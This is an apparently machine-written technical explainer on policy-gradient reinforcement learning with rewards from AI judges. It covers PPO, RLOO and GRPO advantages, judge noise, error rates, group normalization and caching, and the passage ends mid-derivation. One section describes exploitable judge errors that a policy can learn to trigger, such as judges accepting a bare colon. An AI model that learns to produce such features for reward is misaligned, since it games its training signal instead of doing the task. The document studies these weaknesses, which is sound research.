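# Policy-gradient reinforcement learning with AI-generated rewards: variance, stability and sample cost

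## How a policy gradient learns from a reward, and how a model comes to supply it

In policy-gradient reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a scoring system grades it, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs like the highly graded ones more likely. Companies that build large language models use it after pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) to teach abilities that are easier to grade than to demonstrate, such as solving a hard problem or writing a helpful reply. In the first such systems, people supplied the judgements behind the grades, but increasingly another language model does. Grading by a model costs far less than grading by a person and can be used for tasks where no program can check the answer. However, the model's grades may be wrong, it may grade the same output differently each time, and it uses computing power that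 could have gone into training.

### From a reward to an update

The model being trained is the *policy*, a probability distribution over possible responses to a *prompt*. The probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, answers prompt $x$ with response $y$ is $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. A response sampled during training is a *rollout*, and the *reward* $r(x,y)$ is the number the scoring system assigns to it.

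Training aims at a high expected reward. For one prompt that is a sum over all possible responses, each contributing its probability times its reward. Only the probabilities contain $\theta$, so only they need differentiating, and the identity $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ turns the result back into an average over the policy's own rollouts:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

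*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) gives the policy gradient in this compact form. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction to move the parameters to make this response more likely. The reward sets how far to move, and a negative reward reverses the step. A training program estimates the average by sampling a batch of rollouts, scoring them and averaging the reward-weighted directions.

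The formula uses the reward only as a weight. It doesn't include how the score would change if a word of the response changed, so the scoring system doesn't need to be differentiable. It can be a program, a person, or a commercial model that the developer accesses over the internet and cannot inspect. Implementations enforce this explicitly. For instance, the training recipe in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) treats rewards as constants when it differentiates the loss. This is why a text-generating model can supply the reward, but it also means that a score of 9 has the same effect on the policy whether or not the response deserved it.

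### Why the algorithms subtract a baseline

The formula is correct on average, but the estimate from a single batch can be far from that average. Suppose a policy with one parameter chooses between two responses, A and B, with probability one half each. Under the usual logistic parametrization, the direction term is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. If A scores 9 and B scores 7, a rollout of A gives a gradient estimate of 4.5 and a rollout of B gives −3.5. Their average is 0.5, a small push towards A, the better response. But each estimate is off by 4, and half of them point towards B.

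If we subtract 8 from both scores, a rollout of A gives 1 × 0.5 and a rollout of B gives −1 × −0.5. Both equal 0.5, so the average is unchanged and the variance falls to zero.

The number 8 here is a *baseline*, and what remains after subtracting it is the *advantage*, the weight used in the update. A baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged if it does not depend on the rollout it is subtracted from. This is because the probabilities of all responses sum to 1 whatever $\theta$ is, so a constant weight on every response has an expected gradient of zero. The best baseline is the one that gives the lowest variance, and the usual target is the policy's mean reward on the prompt. Xu and Ding call this the variance-minimizing choice, which is close to true, though the exact minimum also depends on the size of the direction term for each response.

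### Four ways to compute the advantage

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is the simplest of the algorithms in use. It applies the formula above directly, with any baseline the user picks. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) describe the running average of all rewards so far in training as a simple, strong baseline. They also treat the whole response as one action, since it is scored only when the text is complete.

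Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) replaces that average with a learned predictor. A second network, the critic, estimates at each token how much reward is still to come, and the advantage measures how far the outcome beat the estimate. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, added a limit on the size of each update, because they wanted to take several gradient steps on the same batch. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the batch. PPO maximizes

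$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

where $A$ is the advantage and $\varepsilon$ is typically 0.2. If the advantage is positive, the gradient drops to zero once the token has become 20 percent more likely. If it is negative, the gradient drops to zero once the token has become 20 percent less likely. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best run scores 1, Schulman and colleagues measured 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without it.

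Language models may have less need for PPO's clipping and critic. Ahmadian and colleagues compared the algorithms on summarization and dialogue and found that REINFORCE-style training beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 percent in win rate. Clipping affected less than 5 percent of the loss in their runs. They argue that a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, so its gradients vary less than those of a robot controller that starts from random weights. In their view, the variance a critic removes then doesn't justify the bias it adds. Their main comparisons used a trained reward model, which always gives the same text the same score. A judge whose scores for the same text vary adds variance that their argument from pretraining does not cover.

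PPO also needs a lot of memory. It can require four models to be loaded at once (the policy, a reference copy of it, the critic and the reward model), and the critic is usually about as large as the policy. Two later methods get their baseline from extra rollouts instead of a critic.

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each with the mean of the others. For $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$,

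$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Because a rollout's own reward stays out of its baseline, the gradient estimate remains exactly unbiased.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the report on a mathematics model by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. It also samples a group of responses per prompt, but subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

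$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage and uses it in PPO's clipped objective. It also adds a *KL penalty* to the loss, a term that grows as the policy drifts from a reference model. The DeepSeekMath run used 64 rollouts per question and made a single update after each round of sampling, so $\rho$ equals 1 and the clip has no effect. DeepSeek also used GRPO for its general-purpose models, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the same advantage formula.

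The two group methods, RLOO and GRPO, differ mainly in that GRPO divides the advantage by the standard deviation. Lambert (2025) shows in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that without this division, GRPO's advantage is RLOO's advantage times the constant $(G-1)/G$.

### One group, worked through

Suppose a policy writes four summaries of an article and a judge model scores them 8, 6, 5 and 5 out of 10. The mean is 6. The squared deviations are 4, 0, 1 and 1, which average 1.5, so the standard deviation is 1.22. Dividing each deviation by 1.22 gives the GRPO advantages in the table. The last column repeats the calculation with a score of 7 for summary D, as if the judge had returned it on another call.

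| Summary | Score | Score minus mean | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage | GRPO advantage if D scores 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | +2 | +2.67 | +1.63 | +1.34 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.45 |
| C | 5 | −1 | −1.33 | −0.82 | −1.34 |
| D | 5 | −1 | −1.33 | −0.82 | +0.45 |

The update makes A more likely and C and D less likely, and it neither encourages nor discourages B. With the other verdict on D, it would have encouraged D and discouraged B, even though B's text and score were the same. In a group method, every score is part of every other rollout's baseline, so one unstable verdict changes the update for the whole group.

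*OR Else* (2026), a paper on limiting the size of policy updates, points out that the advantage estimate depends on group size, the diversity of the rewards, and the convention for the standard deviation. Some code divides the sum of squared deviations by $G-1$ instead of $G$ (PyTorch's standard function does so by default), which lowers A's advantage above from 1.63 to 1.41. With 64 rollouts, the two conventions differ by less than 1 percent.

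The diversity of rewards matters more. If all four summaries score 5, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. If three score 5 and one scores 6, the standard deviation is only 0.43, and the lone 6 receives an advantage of 1.73, more than the clear winner received in the first group. The division enlarges small differences whether they reflect quality or noise in the judge's scoring. Lambert discusses a variant, Dr. GRPO, that removes the division for a related reason. Dividing gives extra weight to questions that the policy almost always or almost never answers correctly. Removing it also reduces the weight on hard questions where a single rollout succeeded, which may be the most instructive ones.

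### Three kinds of AI-made reward

A language model can enter this loop at different points.

A language model can label training data for a *reward model*, a network that learns to output a single score. The first documented large-scale use was Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) sampled pairs of responses to harmful prompts and asked a language model, in a multiple-choice question, which response better fit a given principle, drawn from a set on the order of ten. They mixed these AI preferences about harmlessness with human preferences about helpfulness, trained a preference model on the mixture, and used its score as the reward for reinforcement learning. The AI labeller finishes before the policy starts training, and the reward during training is a fixed function of the text.

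A fixed reward model is trained on responses from an early version of the policy, and the policy's responses look less and less like that data as it changes. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, call such a reward model "stale". They first compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using a reward model in both cases. Human evaluators preferred the RLAIF summaries to the starting model's 71 percent of the time and the RLHF summaries 73 percent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers then replaced the reward model with a language model that scored each rollout during training.

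A generative model that supplies the reward is called a *judge*, and its output on one call is a *verdict*. Lee and colleagues prompted their judge to rate a response from 1 to 10. Instead of sampling one score, they averaged all ten, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. A judge that puts 60 percent on 7 and 40 percent on 8 returns 7.4. People preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 74 percent of the time, and to those from a policy trained with a reward model fitted to the same small judge's labels 60 percent of the time. For helpful dialogue, the judge was the same checkpoint the policy started from. These results come from a real AI judge, but its scoring rule removes most of the variation between calls. A judge that writes out its reasoning before stating a score loses that stability unless the developer also fixes how it samples. Lambert notes that practitioners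 often set the sampling temperature to zero for this purpose.

A *rubric* breaks the judgement into a list of written criteria, often specific to one prompt. A judge checks the criteria, and a formula combines the results into a reward. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a prompt that asks a museum curator for five obscure artifacts. Its hard rules require exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period, while softer principles cover clarity and engaging language. Some rubrics give criteria weights from 1 to 5 and common mistakes negative weights. Each criterion is easier to judge than overall quality, but the list can be wrong, so a response may satisfy every criterion and still miss what the designer wanted.

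Rubric rewards spread from late 2024 into 2025. Developers had seen large gains from *verifiable rewards*, where a program checks a mathematical answer against a key or runs code against tests, and they wanted something similar for science, research reports and long-form writing. Lambert now regards rubric training as established for scientific reasoning and factuality. Anthropic has also continued to train its Claude models with the older approach, Constitutional AI, according to Lambert.

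In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) of Alibaba's Qwen-Character Team use GRPO to train a model that compares two responses, writes a critique and names the better one. During training, a correct choice earns 1 point, plus a bonus if OpenAI's gpt-5-mini finds that the critique's main arguments overlap enough with those of a human critic. The team first checked gpt-5-mini on 49 hand-labelled examples. It agreed with the label on 24 when asked directly whether a critique was sound, and on 42 when given the human critique to compare against. The same judge can thus be nearly useless or fairly dependable depending on the task it is given, although 49 examples allow only a rough estimate. The stronger gemini-2.5-pro reached 45 with the same comparison, but the team chose the smaller model partly for its price.

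### What can be wrong with a verdict

A judge's verdict is wrong when it differs from the *true reward*, the score the designer intends. The true reward is often unavailable during training, which is why a judge is needed. It also depends on what the designer values. Gupta and Joshi (2026) observe in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that a correct answer reached by faulty steps counts as a success if the designer cares about answers and as an error if the designer cares about reasoning. Wang and colleagues found this problem in Gemini-2.5-pro, which gave a flawed critique for 26 percent of its correct choices, by their automated measure. A reward based only on the choice would have counted those cases as successes.

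*Judge noise* is the variation between repeated verdicts on the same response, such as the 5 and the 7 for summary D. It differs from error. For example, two judges might each reject a fifth of all good responses. The first rejects any given good response on one call in five. The second rejects the same fifth on every call, perhaps because they use an unusual format, and always accepts the rest. Only the first judge is noisy, so asking again helps only with that one.

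Two rates describe the errors in a judge's pass/fail verdicts. The *false positive rate* is the share of bad responses that the judge accepts, and the *false negative rate* is the share of good responses that it rejects. Both can be large. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, in which a language-model verifier accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 percent of right ones. A rule-based checker on the same problems accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4 percent of right ones. Subtracting both rates from one gives Youden's index, *J*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0.50 for this language-model verifier. When errors are random, *J* scales the learning signal.

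Error rates don't show whether errors are random or systematic. An error is *random* if its probability depends only on whether the response is truly good or bad, and *systematic* if it depends on some other feature of the prompt or response. Lee and colleagues found a systematic error when they collected preferences. Their labeller's choice depended partly on which response came first, and more so when the labeller was a small model. They ran every comparison twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. This works because the experimenter controls the order, but the policy controls the features of the response itself. A systematic false positive that the policy can learn to produce is a *triggerable error*, which Gupta and Joshi call exploitable. Their survey includes language-model judges that approve a response consisting of a single colon.

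Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, and AI preference data the reverse. If this also holds for live judging, systematic errors are a bigger concern than random ones. Experiments do not always focus on systematic errors. In many studies, researchers simulate a judge by taking a reliable checker, typically one for mathematics or code, and flipping its verdicts at a rate they choose. They then know the true reward and the error rates exactly, but they study only the errors they thought to inject, whereas a real judge mixes several kinds in unknown proportions.

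### Noise, direction and cost

An AI-generated reward therefore raises three separate questions. How much does the gradient from one batch differ from the average across batches? Does following that average raise the true reward, or only the judge's score? How much compute does the reward require?

Fixing one problem can leave another unsolved or make it worse. A better baseline reduces the variance of the gradient estimate but does not correct a judge that favours the wrong responses. Averaging several verdicts per rollout reduces judge noise, but it leaves systematic errors in place and multiplies the number of calls. The DeepSeekMath run sampled 64 rollouts per question, so a live judge would make 64 calls per question. Three verdicts per rollout would raise that to 192 calls, and a ten-criterion rubric with one call per criterion would raise it to 640.

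## Where gradient variance comes from when the judge is random

A policy-gradient estimate is noisy even when the reward is exact, because each batch contains only a few of the possible prompts and responses. A judge that scores the same response differently from call to call adds more noise. The effect of this added noise depends on how large it is compared with the real differences between responses, and on how the training algorithm turns scores into advantages.

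### The parts of a verdict

A judge's verdict $v$ on response $y$ to prompt $x$ is the sum of three terms:

$$v = r^*(x,y) + e(x,y) + \eta$$

The first term is the true reward. The second is the judge's average error on this response, the gap between the true reward and the mean of many verdicts. The remainder on each call is the judge noise $\eta$, which has mean zero by definition.

For a given response, the direction term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is fixed, so its product with $\eta$ averages to zero over repeated calls. This leaves

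$$\mathbb{E}[v\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r^* + e)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big]$$

Judge noise therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The average error stays in it, and training raises $r^* + e$ instead of $r^*$.

Noise does raise the variance. If it has standard deviation $\sigma(x,y)$, and the developer averages $m$ independent verdicts per rollout, it adds

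$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sigma^2(x,y)}{m}\,\big\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big\|^2\right]$$

to the variance of one rollout's gradient, summed over all parameters. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, prove a more general result for several language models that share one reward. The variance splits into a part that no baseline removes, a part due to using a baseline other than the best one, and a part due to zero-mean noise. With a single model, the noise part is the expression above.

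The squared length of the direction term makes noise more harmful on long responses. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) show in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that a bound on this squared length grows in proportion to the number of tokens. So the same noise of 0.1 in a verdict can add far more gradient variance after a long agent session than after a short answer.

Averaging four verdicts per rollout cuts the noise term to a quarter but leaves $e$ unchanged. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models that score essays, concludes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate".

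When verdicts are pass/fail, even random errors shift a response's average reward. Suppose a judge accepts a certain good response on 80 percent of calls. The true reward is 1 and the mean verdict is 0.8, so the average error is −0.2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4. Averaging more calls brings the mean closer to 0.8, not to 1. If the judge accepts all good responses at this rate, the average error only narrows the reward gap between good and bad responses.

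### Variance from prompts, rollouts and verdicts

Consider a batch with $n$ prompts, $G$ rollouts per prompt and $m$ verdicts per rollout. For a fixed baseline, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, split the covariance of the batch gradient into a part between prompts and a part within them. Judge noise splits the second part again:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat g) = \frac{\Sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{n} + \frac{\Sigma_{\text{rollout}}}{nG} + \frac{\Sigma_{\text{verdict}}}{nGm}$$

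Extra verdicts shrink only the last term. Extra rollouts on the same prompts shrink the last two, and extra prompts shrink all three. So if a good baseline required no extra computation, the best way to use a fixed number of rollouts would be to sample one per prompt.

Choi and colleagues checked this on a 7-billion-parameter model. They held the total number of rollouts constant and compared one rollout per prompt with eight, using baselines from separate rollouts in both cases so that baseline quality could not affect the result. Eight per prompt consistently gave higher variance, and the gap was wider when the prompts came from several domains. In *Critical Batch Size for LLM Policy Optimization*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues split the variance in a similar way for GRPO and add that reusing old rollouts increases the within-prompt variance as the policy drifts.

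Ordinary sampling already adds a lot of noise to the policy gradient. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, measured the gradient's length for batches of 256 to 2,048 responses and found that it shrank in proportion to the batch size to the power −0.47. The exponent would be −0.5 if the gradient were entirely noise and 0 if it were entirely signal.

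How much judge noise adds to the reward variance depends on the task. On a prompt that the policy solves half the time, exact pass/fail rewards have a variance of 0.25, and judge noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would add 0.01, or 4 percent. If the judge instead grades four similar essays whose true scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the same noise doubles the variance.

### When the noise is as large as the differences

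In that second case, the verdicts have a variance of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Their correlation with the true scores is $0.1/\sqrt{0.02}$, or about 0.71. With four verdicts per response the noise variance falls to 0.0025 and the correlation rises to about 0.89. In general,

$$\text{correlation} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma^2/m}}$$

The advantages have the same correlation with the true advantages as the judge's scores have with the true scores, because subtracting a common mean and dividing by a common number do not change a correlation. In a small group, the observed correlation varies around this value. If the noise is normally distributed and two responses have true scores that differ by 0.1, ranking them by one verdict each gives the wrong order 24 percent of the time. Averaging four verdicts for each response reduces this to 8 percent.

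More rollouts can make up for the judge's noise. If better and worse responses have direction terms of similar length, and the algorithm doesn't rescale the advantages, the within-prompt variance is roughly proportional to the variance of the scores. The single-verdict judge then requires about twice as many rollouts as a noiseless one for the same precision, and the four-verdict judge requires 1.25 times as many. Which of the two judges is cheaper to use depends on the prices of a rollout and a judge call.

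In *Learning to Present*, Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO to make slide decks, using language models for part of the reward. They treat $\sigma_{\text{true}}^2/\sigma^2$ as a signal-to-noise ratio and write that learning becomes unreliable when it is below 1. The formula has no threshold at 1. At a ratio of 0.25, the correlation is still 0.45, and training would need about five times as many rollouts as with a noiseless judge. That may be too many to run in practice, but the average update would still be in the right direction.

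### What group normalization does to errors

A group baseline removes any error that all rollouts in the group share. If a judge scores four summaries of one article a point too high, giving them 9, 7, 6 and 6 instead of 8, 6, 5 and 5, the mean also rises by one point and the advantages don't change. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which cancels errors of scale, such as those from a judge that uses only half the range.

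Harshness is therefore less of a problem in training than in an exam, but judges make other errors too. In an exploratory comparison in *LLM Judges as Raters*, removing each judge's average severity narrowed the gap to a human benchmark but did not close it. The remaining errors differed from essay to essay, and a group baseline does not remove such errors.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation causes trouble when the responses are equally good. Suppose four responses all deserve 0.70, and the judge returns 0.71, 0.69, 0.70 and 0.72. The standard deviation is 0.011, and the GRPO advantages are +0.45, −1.34, −0.45 and +1.34. These are as large as in a group with real differences, because the squared advantages in a GRPO group always average 1 unless all the scores are equal. Without the division, no advantage would exceed 0.015 in magnitude.

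Averaging more verdicts does not help in such a group, because it shrinks the noise and the standard deviation by the same factor, so the advantages stay the same size after division. In the slide study each group had only two decks, so normalization turned any difference in score into +1 and −1. Decks scored 0.700 and 0.701 would have produced advantages as large as decks scored 0.2 and 0.9.

Pass/fail verdicts limit the amplification. In a group of eight, the standard deviation is either zero or between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it cannot weight one group much more than another. But a wrong verdict can still create an update where there should be none. If all eight responses are wrong and the judge independently accepts each with 10 percent probability, 57 percent of such groups will contain at least one false positive. A lone false positive receives an advantage of 2.65.

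Dividing by the group's standard deviation also makes the expected gradient depend on the noise. If true rewards and judge noise each have a standard deviation of 0.1, the observed rewards in a large group have a standard deviation of about 0.14, which shrinks the true part of each advantage by 29 percent. For the same noise, the shrinkage is greater in groups whose true rewards differ less.

In their control tasks, Wei and colleagues focused on Dr. GRPO, the variant that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. They found that with continuous rewards, standard deviations can differ by orders of magnitude between groups, so dividing by them gives uninformative groups too much weight. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists the same division among methods that accept some bias in exchange for lower variance. The two views are compatible. Putting all prompts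 on one scale can steady training when the spread within groups mostly reflects real differences between responses, but this is least likely to hold when a judge gives continuous scores to similar responses.

### How much judges vary in practice

How often a judge repeats its verdict depends heavily on its sampling temperature, which controls how often it picks less probable tokens. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) summarizes earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95 percent of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70 percent of the time at temperature 1. For a pass/fail judge, the noise variance is half the rate at which repeated verdicts disagree. Agreement of 70 percent would mean a noise variance of 0.15, while the variance of the true outcomes is at most 0.25.

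The essay audit found a similar pattern. Using temperature 0.7 instead of 0 accounted for 38 to 100 percent of the variance between repeated scores, depending on the judge, but the average severity of all 11 judges tested this way shifted by at most 9 points on a 1,000-point scale. Lowering the temperature made these judges more repeatable but barely changed how harsh or lenient they were. For this reason, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), which has two small open models score every response three times, reports self-consistency separately from agreement with human ratings.

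Most of the essay judges look dependable even at temperature 0.7. For nine of the twelve, a single call reached 0.8 on a coefficient that measures the share of score variation due to stable differences between essays. This figure would probably be lower in training, because rollouts from one policy on one prompt tend to be more alike than essays by different writers. At 0.8, the noise variance is a quarter of the variance between essays. If the true scores of the rollouts in a group have half the standard deviation of those of the essays, their variance equals the noise variance, and the correlation drops to 0.71, as in the earlier example.

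Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical output. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a large Qwen model, given the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, produced 80 different completions. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

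The cause is rounding. A computer rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. In the programs that run a language model, the order depends partly on how many requests are processed together, which depends on other users' traffic. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny numerical change can switch which one is selected, and the rest of the text follows from the new token. When Thinking Machines replaced these programs with versions that keep the order fixed, all 1,000 completions were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the improved fixed-order version took 42 seconds instead of 26.

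This was not a judging task, and two different explanations can lead to the same score. But a judge that reasons at length before giving a score has many near-ties in that reasoning.

The data company Scale AI saw larger changes when it used commercial models to judge a chatbot for students. Metrics from the same evaluation differed by as much as 10 to 15 percent from one day to the next. The company blames unannounced model updates and mixture-of-experts routing, which sends each token to a few specialized subnetworks and may be influenced by the other requests in a batch. The Qwen model in the Feynman test also uses this routing, but fixing the order of arithmetic alone removed its variation, so routing need not be the cause. Commercial servers may behave differently.

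Independent noise mostly averages out over a long evaluation, so a shift in the overall metric suggests that many verdicts moved together. A group baseline would largely cancel such a shared shift if the judge scored the whole group at the same time. To reduce the variance, Scale AI used a panel of three judges with slightly different prompts. This cut the variance by at least half, compared with the two thirds expected from three fully independent judges.

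For the slide generator, Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam put the noise at about 0.10 for each component that relies on a language model, on a scale from 0 to 1, and at about 0.03 for the total reward. The total is a weighted mean of six components. Programs compute three of them, covering structure, rendering and content, with almost no noise. Two are aesthetic scores from Claude Opus 4.6, and the last measures how well a language model can reconstruct the original brief from the finished slides. These three have weights of 1.5, 1.5 and 2 out of 10, so independent noise of 0.10 in each gives

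$$\frac{0.10 \times \sqrt{1.5^2 + 1.5^2 + 2^2}}{10} \approx 0.029$$

This is about a third of the component noise, although the paper describes it as an order of magnitude smaller. The weights also shrink the signal. If several decks differ only in one aesthetic component, and their scores on it have a spread of 0.10, their totals have a spread of only 0.015, about half the noise in the total. A mixed reward is steadier only to the extent that its deterministic components also reflect real differences in quality.

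### What caching verdicts fixes

Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam store each aesthetic score under a fingerprint of the slide's content and reuse it when the same content appears again. This saves judge calls and gives identical slides the same reward.

Caching the judge's scores helps most when the reward is a difference between two scores. For example, one slide-deck environment rewards each step by the change in the deck's quality since the previous step. With a cache, the judge scores only the edited slides. Otherwise it would also rescore untouched slides, and noise in those scores would be counted as a change in quality.

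Caching a verdict preserves the noise in the first draw, so every later update on that response repeats the same error. If a policy gives the same short answer 100 times during training and each verdict has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 100 fresh verdicts would be off by about 0.01, while a single cached verdict used in all 100 updates would typically be off by about 0.1. Caching hardly matters for long responses, because the policy rarely writes the same long text twice.

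Temperature 0 has a similar drawback, because a judge that would otherwise accept a borderline response on 51 percent of calls accepts it every time. The probability-weighted score that Lee and colleagues used avoids both problems because it is the mean of the judge's score distribution instead of one draw from it.

### Critics and group baselines under noise

A baseline cannot remove the judge noise in a rollout's own verdict, and a baseline computed from other verdicts adds more noise to the advantage. With a leave-one-out baseline in a group of eight, the other seven verdicts add one seventh as much judge-noise variance as the rollout's own verdict. A baseline free of judge noise would therefore reduce the judge-noise variance in the advantage by only an eighth, compared with a half in a group of two.

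Some methods get a steadier baseline without enlarging the group. Xu and Ding keep a running reward estimate for each prompt, based on roughly the last 8 to 25 rewards. The more the policy has changed, the less weight the estimate gives to old rewards. Choi and colleagues train a linear probe that predicts the expected reward from the policy's internal activations. They sample two rollouts per prompt and compute each one's baseline from the other's activations, which keeps the gradient unbiased.

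PPO's critic predicts the reward at every token, so PPO can credit a token with the rise in the critic's prediction after it, instead of relying on the final reward alone. This technique is called *bootstrapping*. The final verdict and its noise then have less effect on the credit given to early tokens, but the critic's prediction errors have more effect and can bias the gradient.

Wei and colleagues, working at Scale Labs, the research group of Scale AI, compared PPO and GRPO in November 2026 in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They varied the batch size and the amount of bootstrapping. To explain the results, they approximate how well a batch gradient lines up with the true policy gradient (the expected cosine of the angle between them) as

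$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

Here $B$ is the number of rollouts in the batch, $c$ is the alignment of the method's average gradient with the true gradient, and $\nu$ is the noise scale, which is the variance divided by the squared length of the average gradient. A larger batch reduces the effect of $\nu$ but cannot raise the alignment above $c$. Bootstrapping typically lowers both $c$ and $\nu$, so a critic should help most when batches are small.

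The training runs mostly followed this pattern. On mathematics problems with a 3-billion-parameter model, the best PPO variant led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points at batches of 4 and 16 rollouts. At 1,024 and 4,096 rollouts, GRPO led or tied every PPO variant. On long tasks in a computer terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batches of 128 and 512, and the methods were within 0.6 points of each other at 2,048. The terminal results come from one training run per setting.

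PPO's early lead can justify using a critic. In the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 rollouts per batch matched GRPO with 512, using 91 GPU-hours to GRPO's 342. But at 2,048 rollouts, GRPO matched PPO with 18 to 29 percent less compute.

The critic helped more in longer tasks. In a simulated pendulum task, GRPO overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO at a batch size of 4 when episodes lasted 5 steps, but only at a batch size of 65,536 when they lasted 200. De Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025) had already found in *Learning Without Critics?* that critic-free methods did worse than PPO in classical control tasks, except over short horizons. The later pendulum results suggest that part of such a gap depends on batch size.

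Wei and colleagues did not vary judge noise; their rewards came from simulators, answer checks and hidden tests. Under their formula, multiplying both methods' noise scales by the same factor multiplies the batch size at which GRPO overtakes PPO by that factor. If a noisier judge doubled both scales, PPO would keep its lead up to batches twice as large, and bootstrapping might extend the lead further by damping the effect of the final verdict. But the critic must learn from the same noisy verdicts. In the PPO runs of Li and colleagues, the critic's gradient was already much noisier than the policy's and hardly shrank as batches grew.

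Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested their method, *VIMPO*, with noisy rewards, which they simulated by corrupting a reliable mathematics checker. The method needs no critic. For each token, it computes the log-ratio of the token's probability under the policy to its probability under a frozen reference model. The first of its two losses, the only one that includes the reward, pulls the sum of the KL-corrected log-ratios over a response towards the response's reward minus the group mean. The second, a PPO-style loss, uses each token's corrected log-ratio as that token's advantage.

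In a comparison of VIMPO and GRPO, each pass/fail reward was flipped with a probability of 25 percent. In a group where half the responses are right, the flipped rewards have a correlation of 0.5 with the true ones. After 200 steps, VIMPO averaged 35.9 percent on four mathematics benchmarks and GRPO averaged 32.2 percent. With clean rewards and full-length training, VIMPO averaged 39.5 percent and GRPO 37.4 percent.

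VIMPO's lead was larger with noise (3.7 points) than without it (2.1 points). But the noisy runs were also shorter, and VIMPO generally learns faster, so the gap at 200 steps could be wider even if VIMPO is no more resistant to noise. Kang and colleagues suggest that the method is less sensitive because a wrong reward does not directly scale the token-level update. A wrong reward does still scale the gradient of the first loss, much as in an ordinary policy gradient. The comparison used one 4-billion-parameter model and one random seed. It included no PPO run, so it does not show whether a trained critic would have worked as well or better with the flipped rewards.

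## The view that random judge errors slow learning without changing its end

When a pass/fail judge makes random errors, its average verdict on good responses falls and its average verdict on bad responses rises. If good responses still score higher on average, the expected update favours them. On this view, the errors slow learning, but a long enough run should end with the same policy that a perfect judge would have produced.

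Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for this view in *Rate or Fate?*. They derive how quickly GRPO removes bad responses when the judge has fixed false positive and false negative rates. They find that the direction of learning depends on the two rates only through Youden's index, *J*.

### How the error rates enter the update

Take a single prompt, and let $p$ be the probability that the policy's response to it is bad. Let $f_+$ and $f_-$ be the judge's false positive and false negative rates, so that $J = 1 - f_+ - f_-$. The share of all responses that it accepts is

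$$q = (1-p)(1-f_-) + p f_+ = 1 - f_- - Jp$$

Each verdict is 0 or 1, so the standard deviation of the reward is $s = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. In a large group, GRPO subtracts $q$ from each verdict and divides by $s$. A good response receives an average verdict of $1-f_-$ and a bad one an average of $f_+$, which gives the average advantages

$$\bar A_{\text{good}} = \frac{1 - f_- - q}{s} = \frac{Jp}{s}, \qquad \bar A_{\text{bad}} = \frac{f_+ - q}{s} = -\frac{J(1-p)}{s}$$

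The gap between them is $J/s$.

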